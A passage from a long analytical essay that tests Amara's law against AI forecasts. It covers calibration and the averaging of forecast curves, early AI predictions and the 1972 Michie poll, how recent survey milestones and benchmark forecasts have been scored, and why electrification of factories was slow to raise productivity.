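With 64 failures by the end of 2020, this comes to 20% by 2036. The same formula gives 13% for ten years and 61% for a hundred, a gap of 47 points. If the yearly chance were known, 13% in ten years would imply 76% in a hundred. Not knowing the chance makes the gap smaller, because each year of failure is a reason to think the problem is harder.

Davidson rejected this version because it assumes a 50% chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year of trying. His preferred estimate starts far lower, also counts researchers' work and computing power as trials, and gives 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. It puts the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The inputs are subjective, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036. But the calculation doesn't depend on excitement about recent products, and the probability still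 more than doubles between the two dates. When he modelled AGI as a series of goals that researchers must reach in order, this mainly lowered the probability in the early decades, for which the survey respondents also gave lower probabilities.

### Amara's law for dates

Amara's law is about effects, but the reading under test applies it to arrival dates. To state that version, let *P*(*t*) be the probability people give to the event happening within *t* years, and *C*(*t*) the probability they would give if they were calibrated. The law then becomes:

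- **Short run:** *P*(*t*) is greater than *C*(*t*) when *t* is small.
- **Long run:** *P*(*t*) is less than *C*(*t*) when *t* is large.

If ten years counts as the short run and a hundred as the long run, it follows that

*P*(100) − *P*(10) < *C*(100) − *C*(10)

People who make the error Amara described give too high a probability for ten years and too low a probability for a hundred. They spread the possible dates too widely, which makes the gap between their two estimates too narrow. This is the main reason not to read the surveys' wide gap as a sign of the bias.

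*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives a way to test forecasts for this fault. The test uses the probability the forecaster gave to each event happening by the date it did happen. For a calibrated forecaster, this probability is below 10% for a tenth of events, below 50% for half, and above 90% for a tenth. Over many events, a calibrated forecaster's values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If the variance is smaller, the values bunch in the middle and the forecasts are *overdispersed*, or too spread out. If it is larger, the forecaster was too sure of the dates.

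The test needs many events, but HLMI can arrive only once. If it arrived when a researcher's curve had reached 30%, that value would be unsurprising whether the researcher's forecasts were calibrated, overdispersed or overconfident.

Evidence from politics suggests that ordinary forecasters leave too narrow a gap between their estimates for shorter and longer periods. In a class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock says they had difficulty distinguishing the chance that Bashar al-Assad would fall from power in Syria within six months from the chance that he would fall within twelve. Barbara Mellers tested the same weakness by asking separate groups about three months and about six. Regular forecasters gave 40% and 41%. If the chance stayed constant over time, 40% over three months would imply 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six,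 which is close to the 28% that a constant chance would imply. Regular forecasters did better on her other questions, though they still paid too little attention to the time frame.

This is hard to apply directly to AI surveys, because a respondent who fills in three horizons side by side will almost certainly notice that they differ. But a group with no gap between its ten-year and hundred-year answers would give much more reason to suspect bias than a group with a wide gap.

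### Amara's law for effects

The original version of the law is about effects, so it can be illustrated without probabilities. Suppose a hypothetical technology's effect starts at 1 unit and doubles every four years, while the effect people expect starts at zero and grows by 5 units a year. In the earlier notation, the forecast effect is *F*(*h*) = 5*h* and the actual effect is *E*(*h*) = 2^(*h*/4).

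| Years | Forecast effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 32 |
| 30 | 150 | 181 |
| 40 | 200 | 1,024 |

The forecast is almost nine times too high at year 10 and about a fifth of the actual effect at year 40. The actual effect overtakes it after about 29 years. In this example, one mistake about the shape of growth produces both the early overestimate and the later underestimate in Amara's law, without anyone swinging from enthusiasm to gloom. The forecast again understates the difference between the near and far figures, since it rises by 150 units between years 10 and 40 while the actual effect rises by 1,018.

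People do make mistakes of this kind. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, showed online participants several weeks of real COVID-19 case counts and asked them to predict the count some weeks later. In these early results, participants guessed too low, which the researchers attribute to a general tendency to underestimate exponential growth. This supports only the long-run half of the law. It doesn't explain why anyone would expect 5 units a year from a technology whose effect grows by about 0.2 units in its first year. Hype might explain that, but it is a different error from underestimating exponential growth.

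The long-run half of Amara's law also depends on growth continuing. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks writes that the storage of an iPod costing up to $400 grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of yearly doubling would have meant about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256, because storage stopped growing so fast once it could hold most people's music. If the invented technology's effect stopped growing at 100 units, the straight-line forecast would be too high at year 40 and in every later year, so the long-run half of the law would fail even though the short-run half held.

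### What averaging does to the curve

An aggregate forecast can be too spread out, or overdispersed, even if no individual forecast is. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that if several forecasters are calibrated but don't always agree, the average of their curves is overdispersed. The average curve's value on the day of the event is the average of the individual curves' values on that day. Averages of differing numbers vary less than the numbers themselves, so the average curve's values bunch in the middle. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the result to forecasts of when something will happen, which is what the AI surveys ask for.

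A made-up example shows the effect on the gap. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen within ten years, between ten and a hundred years, or after a hundred years. Two forecasters each have an independent clue, which points to the right period 80% of the time and to each wrong one 10% of the time. Both clues point to the middle period. Each forecaster should give a 10% chance within ten years and a 90% chance within a hundred, so their average is the same. But someone who had seen both clues would give 1.5% within ten years and 98.5% within a hundred. The average is therefore too high in the short run and too low in the long run, as Amara's law for dates requires, even though neither forecaster made a mistake.

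The main reports on the AI Impacts surveys average respondents' curves in this way. The average curve's slow climb after the median year could therefore come from disagreement among respondents, even if they share no tendency to underestimate the long run. The effect is probably weaker than in the example, since AI researchers see much of the same evidence.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites work by Stephen Hora showing that averaging can also bring overconfident forecasts closer to calibration. If individual researchers are too sure of their dates, the wider spread of an averaged forecast might be about right. Whether the aggregate curve is too flat therefore depends on how overconfident the individuals are, which its shape alone doesn't show.

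### Three meanings of "consistent with Amara's law"

People who call the gap consistent with Amara's law could mean that the gap shows the bias the law describes, that researchers have already corrected for that bias, or only that the gap doesn't contradict the law. These claims need very different evidence.

A wide gap between the ten-year and hundred-year forecasts is weak evidence against the bias that Amara's law describes, not for it. The law says that people expect too much of the next ten years, yet most researchers gave general intelligence a low chance of arriving in that time. They could still be biased, in which case the gap should be even wider. But suppose, for illustration, that 60% of groups with the bias and 90% of groups without it have a wide gap. A reader who thought a group had a 50% chance of being biased should lower that to 40% on learning that its gap is wide.

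The correction reading is more promising. Suppose someone first estimates a 25% chance within ten years and 75% within a hundred. They know Amara's law, so they lower the near figure and raise the far one. One way to do both is to square the odds. Odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 9, or 10%, and odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, or 90%.

| Forecast | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
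| First impression | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| After one correction | 10% | 90% | 80 |
| After a second correction | 1.2% | 98.8% | 98 |

The correction widens the gap from 50 points to 80. But someone who has never heard of Amara could also arrive at 10% and 90% by reasoning about missing discoveries, as in the previous section, so the figures alone can't show that a correction took place. In the last row, a reader mistakes a wide gap for the bias, corrects a forecast that its author had already corrected, and ends up almost certain about both horizons without having learned anything about AI.

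Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, offers some support for the correction reading. He found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had learned from the field's earlier over-optimism. But correcting for Amara's law also means raising the hundred-year probability, and a researcher who simply moves every date later lowers it. If the ten-year probability falls from 25% to 10% and the hundred-year probability from 75% to 50%, for example, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 40.

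Muehlhauser also reports that when he seemed to change people's minds about what past failed forecasts meant, they rarely changed their overall estimates. He suspected that the reasons they gave had little to do with how they arrived at a date, and said this might be true of his own forecasts too. If so, few researchers systematically correct their forecasts.

The gap between researchers' ten-year and hundred-year forecasts is compatible with Amara's law, but this is almost uninformative because the same gap is also compatible with the opposite error or no error. Suppose researchers give a milestone a 20% chance of happening within ten years and an 80% chance within a hundred. If calibrated forecasts would be 10% and 95%, the researchers fit Amara's law. If calibrated forecasts would be 40% and 60%, they have made the opposite error, and if they would be 20% and 80%, there is no error.

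### Two events instead of one

The popular statement of the pattern compares general intelligence within ten years to radical advances within a hundred, so the event changes as well as the horizon. The change of event can produce a large gap on its own. Suppose ten developments would each count as a radical advance, general intelligence is one of them, and each independently has a 10% chance of arriving in any decade. The chance of at least one radical advance within ten years is then 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, compared with 10% for general intelligence alone. General intelligence also has a 65% chance of arriving within a hundred years, so in this example widening the event from one development to ten raises the probability as much as lengthening the wait from ten years to a hundred.

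Comparing a 10% chance of general intelligence within ten years with a nearly 100% chance of some radical advance within a hundred changes both the event and the time span, and gives a gap of 90 points. The gap would be 55 points for general intelligence alone and 35 for radical advances alone. One discovery in AI can bring several advances, so real advances aren't independent as they are in this example, and changing the event would matter less. It would make no difference if all ten advances always arrived together.

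Mixing HLMI and FAOL forecasts produces very different gaps, even though the two are defined as nearly the same event. The figures below are approximate readings from the 2023 aggregate curves.

| Event at 10 years | Event at 100 years | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 23% | HLMI, 82% | 59 |
| FAOL, 7% | FAOL, 52% | 45 |
| FAOL, 7% | HLMI, 82% | 75 |
| HLMI, 23% | FAOL, 52% | 29 |

A careless reader could therefore find a gap of anywhere from 29 to 75 points in a single survey. Muehlhauser warned that people in different surveys may have been forecasting "radically different things", and the same can happen within one set of results. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. Part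 of this difference may come from the wording, because the 2030 question depends on one person's verdict.

### Observations that could decide between them

Only outcomes can test whether forecasters' dates show the bias that Amara's law describes. If forecasters named the years by which each of a hundred milestones had a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving, and they were calibrated, about ten milestones would arrive before their 10% year and about ten after their 90% year. Two or three at each end would support Amara's law, and twenty or thirty at each end would show overconfidence. If early arrivals far outnumbered late ones, the forecasters' dates would have been too late throughout. Individual and average curves need separate scores, because averaging alone can produce the pattern that supports Amara's law. The milestones should also come from different areas of AI, or a single breakthrough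 could decide dozens of them.

Checking the long-term forecasts takes decades. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) suggests studying whether forecasters who are calibrated over periods of up to five years are also calibrated over longer ones. If they are, their short-term scores could partly substitute for waiting, but the evidence for this would have to come from other technologies with a long enough record.

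Testing Amara's law on AI's effects requires forecasts of what AI will do to society, as well as when it will arrive. In the summer of 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's impact by 2040. By then, researchers will be able to compare those answers with what happened. The results would support the law if the same panelists had overestimated AI's impact in the first few years and underestimated its impact by 2040. If they had overestimated both, the results would support the law's short-run claim but contradict its long-run one.

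An experiment could test much sooner whether respondents already correct for Amara's law. Researchers could give a random half of them an account of the law and of past forecasting errors before asking for probabilities. If respondents already make the correction, the account should change their answers little. If it lowers their ten-year probabilities and raises their hundred-year ones, most of them hadn't made it. Records of how individuals reached their figures would also help, particularly if people reported starting with both a higher ten-year figure and a lower hundred-year one.

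No gap of any size could count against the compatibility reading, but outcomes can make Amara's law less likely. For the researchers who gave 20% and 80%, the calibrated ten-year probability was 10% if they fit the law and 40% if they made the opposite error. General intelligence within ten years would therefore multiply the odds of the opposite error, relative to the law, by four. Ten years without it would raise the law's odds by a factor of only 1.5 (90% divided by 60%).

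## How AI forecasts have turned out

Some AI forecasts can now be checked because they are old enough or have already failed. They seem to include both errors that Amara's law describes. Several famous researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected too much too soon, and most forecasters since 2022 have expected too little. But different people made the two errors, about sixty years apart, and most of the recent underestimates are about the next few years rather than the long run.

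### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known failed forecast. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) read the original and found that the claim is weaker in context. Simon was working out which jobs people would still hold in 1980. He expected them to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. He thought machines would be able to do such work, but that it would make more economic sense to leave it to people. Simon therefore wasn't quite predicting HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. He was still wrong by decades about what machines could do, though his list of work that would stay human has proved fairly accurate.

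Other forecasts from the period are harder to excuse. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine-led science in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his target moved from 16 years away to 24.

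A famous quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder, probably doesn't belong on the list. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky was still optimistic about AI. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating it would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

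The public record exaggerates how optimistic early AI researchers were, though nobody can say by how much, because nobody polled them at the time. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but he found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of general intelligence. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs said he was "not at all converted" after Minsky and John McCarthy argued for optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

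Shannon also anticipated the long-run half of Amara's law. He wrote that people extrapolate in a straight line, whereas technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative".

### The poll of 1972

The first known poll came at the end of this period. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. They estimated when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Michie thought such forecasts had no objective basis and that he could only record opinions.

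About 27% of those who answered said 20 years or less, 32% said 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (rounding brings the total to 101%). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) summarises this as a majority expecting 50 years or more. Whether that is right depends on how the 50-year answers are read. Muehlhauser treats them as a range of 20 to 50 years, in which case only 42% expected to wait longer than 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that respondents seem to have had only five options, so a person who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also reads the options as fixed numbers, which makes the median answer 50 years, or 2022.

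When Grace wrote in 2015, time had contradicted only the first group. The 50-year mark has now passed too.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Implied date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Far too early |
| 50 years | 32% | About 2022 | Too early, by an amount that depends on the definition |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Not contradicted |

"Intelligence at adult human level" is vague, so the error in the middle row could be small or large. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists. If they are right, the people who answered "50 years" were wrong by at most four years, but the error is about three decades if the expert panel's dates for its stricter definition are right.

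Either way, the 1972 poll is poor evidence that AI researchers as a group expected too much of the short run. Only about a quarter expected human-level machines within twenty years. The median respondent expected a longer wait than in almost all later surveys, where the typical answer was thirty or forty years. Grace suggests that by 1972 researchers had had about fifteen years to notice how hard the problem was. A poll in 1960 might have produced quite different results.

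### Ninety-five predictions and the Maes–Garreau law

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala, did much to spread the idea that AI forecasts are worthless. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another considerably. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

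Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how the spreadsheet was built and read, and they agreed. The wide disagreement among experts doesn't depend on that mistake, and the later surveys also show wide disagreement.

The popularity of forecasts of 15 to 25 years is more relevant to Amara's law, because forecasts that always put AI about twenty years away will repeatedly overestimate the short run. But the predictions were public statements, which tend to come from people with something exciting to say. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of 65 forecasts from a related collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection that Grace used has 11 other predictions from before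 1980. Michie's poll had more respondents than that, and their median forecast was 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a psychological explanation for short-run optimism. According to the law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date they could live to see. It generalises from a list Pattie Maes of MIT made in 1993 of colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds into computers. Each of them expected this at about the time they would turn seventy, soon enough to save them from dying.

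If the Maes-Garreau law held for AI, forecasters would expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, so older forecasters would predict a shorter wait. A 30-year-old would put AI about forty years away and a 60-year-old about ten, producing a strong negative correlation between age and predicted wait. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation as −0.017, which is practically zero, and many predictions fell well before or well after the end of the forecaster's expected life. Some other effect could be hiding a weak version of the law, but wishful thinking about one's own lifespan doesn't explain the dates in this collection.

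### Milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys

The AI Impacts surveys are more useful for scoring because they asked about specific tasks. Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's 32 milestones with what AI had achieved. By his count, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late, with no consistent bias. The only result outside the researchers' 90% confidence interval was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of Angry Birds.

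Counting early and late arrivals partway through can mislead, because a milestone due in 2026 could only have been early in 2023. A fairer check is to ask how many milestones should have arrived by then. Suppose each had a constant yearly chance that matched its median date. The expected numbers, seven years after the survey, would be:

| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Expected by 2023 | Reached by 2023 |
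|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 11 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 2024–2026 | 17 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 2036–2066 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 |

AI had reached 11 milestones, compared with an expected 14. The shortfall is mostly in the top row, which faintly suggests short-run overestimation, but two missing milestones could easily be due to chance. The overdue milestones included laundry folding, StarCraft and telephone banking. In 1973, Michie explained that researchers misjudge physical skills because everyone is a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects, and so has no idea how difficult it is.

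The 2022 survey covered the same milestones, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones had already happened or happened within months, and researchers had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of happening so early. The median forecast for winning at poker was 2027, although an AI had beaten champions in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five milestones that researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

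The five failures are not independent, because one product decided them all. Nor could any milestone have arrived later than forecast yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. Even so, it is a severe miss when something forecast to take ten years takes three months, and neither caveat explains the mistakes about the past.

Alexander suspects that respondents pick a wait that sounds right for a hard problem and give the same wait whenever anyone asks. He compares this to Platt's law, the observation that AI always seems about thirty years away. The medians support his suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 fell exactly ten years after the survey. In 2022, 16 fell exactly five years after the survey and another 6 exactly ten years after. The forecast date for the typical milestone slipped by three years in the six years between surveys, half as much as it would have if respondents had repeated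 the same wait.

If that is right, the 2016 survey scored well partly by luck. A habit of answering "ten years" produces good forecasts when progress happens to take about that long, but not when the same tasks are only months away.

### A famous mathematics problem

The largest recent miss is in mathematics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a milestone for solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers' aggregate forecast was an even chance that AI would do this by about 2050. That was the latest date for any of the 39 tasks, twenty years later than the date for writing a bestselling novel, and it was even later than the date for HLMI.

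The forecast in the December 2024 survey was no better. Its median date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey and three years after the 2023 one, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

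Under the milestone, people could give the system a list of problems, but the system then had to solve one "without more input from humans". The result wouldn't count if a mathematician suggested the key idea halfway through. The October results are the cleaner test of this condition because OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to thezvi's October 2026 post *New Math from OpenAI*. The milestone also allowed problems from a published collection for the new century, so the system didn't have to solve a Millennium Prize problem. With hundreds of solutions to choose from, AI has almost certainly met the milestone.

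It is less clear whether AI has met a related milestone, which required it to prove theorems fit for top journals "routinely and autonomously", including generating the theorems to prove. The median forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The October results show that AI can do the proving, but not that it can come up with theorems worth proving, because people chose the problems.

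The expert panel's forecasts were closer but still too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) report that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. This is the familiar pattern of a low near-term figure and a much higher long-term one. If the 10% was spread evenly over the years to 2027, the experts gave the event only about a 5% chance of happening as soon as it apparently did, even though substantial help from AI would have counted.

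Here the low near-term probability looks like an underestimate, whereas Amara's law predicts overestimates in the short run. Todd, who is on the same panel, did no better with his estimate of 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw the result. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

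### One-year forecasts for 2025

Short-term forecasts are the easiest to score. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI published the results. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI but were fairly junior. They also expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
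|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
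| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that two thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement, so they had to predict a rise of 16 points rather than 38. On SWE-bench Verified, where o3 raised the starting score to 71.7%, the forecasters overestimated progress. This small error is one of the few clear short-run overestimates in the recent record.

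On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the forecasts were twenty points too low. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI suspects that some ignored the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in a field so close to hacking.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure was too low. The $4.7 billion starting figure used an August 2024 estimate for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old data explain roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times.

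Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. If the three questions were independent, these forecasts implied about a 12% chance of that happening, which is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the forecasts were too low.

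### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, has a shorter record than the AI Impacts surveys but asks more precise questions. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

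A reader of the institute's post noted that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two. That makes the leap less dramatic, but the forecasters were predicting the performance of the best single model, and their forecasts were too slow by years. The Forecasting Research Institute had also found earlier in 2025 that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

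In October 2026 Todd compiled many such comparisons, covering the previous eighteen months. He concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred.

| Forecast | By whom | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
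| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | The scenario *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters | None yet | None yet |

Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months. AI development overall has moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought wildly aggressive.

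Todd blames two mistakes for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Progress tends to multiply low scores, so an advance that takes one score from 2% to 4% would take another from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the second score to reach only 12%.

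If most forecasters missed the same change in the pace of progress, their errors on mathematics, programming and revenue are largely one error repeated. Eighteen months of underestimates are then much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they would be if each row in the table were an independent error. Had progress slowed in 2025, the same forecasters might well have overestimated everything.

### Whether the errors depend on the question

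Forecasts of benchmarks have mostly been too low, though how far off they were depended a lot on the forecaster. The AI Digest group got FrontierMath right for 2025, while most of the LEAP panel expected less than Todd's 32% for a year later. The AI Digest group's belief that HLMI is near doesn't seem to explain its accuracy, because members who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

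Accurate benchmark forecasts don't support an early date for general intelligence. The AI Futures Project notes that, since the group was about right on benchmarks, one might "naively" conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030. But members who expected HLMI later were equally right about benchmarks. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about how much of what matters for AGI the scores measure.

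The only AI forecasts that have clearly tended to be far too early are dates for general intelligence, and most of those misses came from a few prominent people before 1971. Forecasts from the 1972 poll that have come due have had mixed results, and none of the median dates in surveys since 2009 has arrived yet.

Real-world effects matter most for Amara's law in its original form. Of these, forecasters underestimated revenue, overestimated public concern about threefold, and correctly predicted that GDP and employment would barely change. Revenue is probably the best single measure of how much people use AI, so its rapid growth is evidence against the short-run half of the law. But revenue doesn't measure benefit, since a company can pay for AI long before the AI makes it more productive.

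Modern surveys of researchers contain one plausible overestimate. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees of three AI conferences what share of all paid human tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answers were about 22% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The 40% forecast for 2023 looks too high, because AI systems could write essays that year but very few robots could do a cleaner's or a plumber's work. But nobody has measured feasibility across all paid tasks, so a defender of the figure could say that companies hadn't built the systems yet.

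### Why the long-run half is barely tested

Testing whether people underestimate the long run requires old forecasts about distant dates, and there are very few about AI. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, and the collection he studied contains only three published predictions from 1971 to 1992. No hundred-year forecast has come due. The first to do so may be from 1959, when Good thought it "odds on" that somebody would build a useful artificial brain within a hundred years.

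The early optimists' forecasts don't show the long-run underestimate that Amara's law requires. Simon thought machines would be able to do any work by 1980, so he must have expected them to be able to do so in 2026 too, which they still can't. He overestimated both the short run and the long run. Sceptics such as Shannon may yet turn out to have underestimated the long run, but they hadn't overestimated the short run. Simon's optimism in 1960 and the caution of researchers in 2022 show that the field changed its mind, perhaps too far. Together they resemble Amara's law, but they don't show one group making forecasts that were too high for near dates and too low for distant ones.

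People can also detect long-range forecasts that were too pessimistic much sooner than those that were too optimistic. If researchers say AI will need 27 years to do something and it needs three, the error is clear after three years, but if it needs 150, nobody can be sure they were wrong until long after the 27 years are up. The long-range forecasts that people can score today are therefore mostly those that were too pessimistic.

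Suppose researchers give each of a hundred milestones a median of 27 years, and their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a constant yearly chance of arrival. After three years, 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%, will have arrived. Someone who looked only at those seven would conclude that researchers had greatly underestimated progress, even though the forecasts as a whole were unbiased. The mathematics result is harder to dismiss this way, because only six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey had median dates more than ten years away, and the mathematics task had the most distant. But one early arrival isn't enough to show that researchers generally underestimate long-run progress.

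The absence of HLMI at the end of 2025 is only weak evidence against the 2016 survey's forecast of a 10% chance by then. That outcome was 90% likely under the survey's forecast and 99% likely under a hypothetical rival forecast of 1%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should now give the survey's about 48% instead of 50%. If HLMI had arrived, the odds favoring the survey's forecast over the rival would have risen tenfold.

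Several such dates together are also weak evidence. Respondents in 2012–13 gave an easier event a 10% chance by 2022, and respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. These are repeated guesses about much the same development, so if one date passes without the predicted event, the others are likely to as well. A passed median year would be more informative, but no survey since 2009 has reached its median year yet.

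## Why a technology's effects lag behind its invention

Nobody can yet compare a forecast of AI's long-run effects with the outcome, but economists can explain why electric power took about forty years to produce large gains in American factories. If the same causes delay AI's effects, people who expect quick results could be disappointed even if general intelligence arrives when they expect it.

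### How factories went electric

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1900 only 3% of homes used electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes these figures from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he addressed economists who couldn't understand why computers had done so little for productivity, just as an observer in 1900 could have been puzzled about electricity.

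A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this arrangement. Under "group drive", one motor turned a length of shafting that drove a group of machines. This changed the source of power but left the building and the flow of work much as before. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that going further was rarely profitable while the old plants still worked.

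The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines placed in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and one department could stop for alterations while the others kept running. But firms first needed cheap electricity, which came after about 1914 as large regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants. This shift required changes in regulation and finance as well as better engineering. Firms also needed a reason to build new plants, and the strong investment climate of the 1920s gave them one.

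Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by more than 5% a year, up from less than 1% a year over the previous thirty years or so. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something they shared rather than a few isolated inventions.

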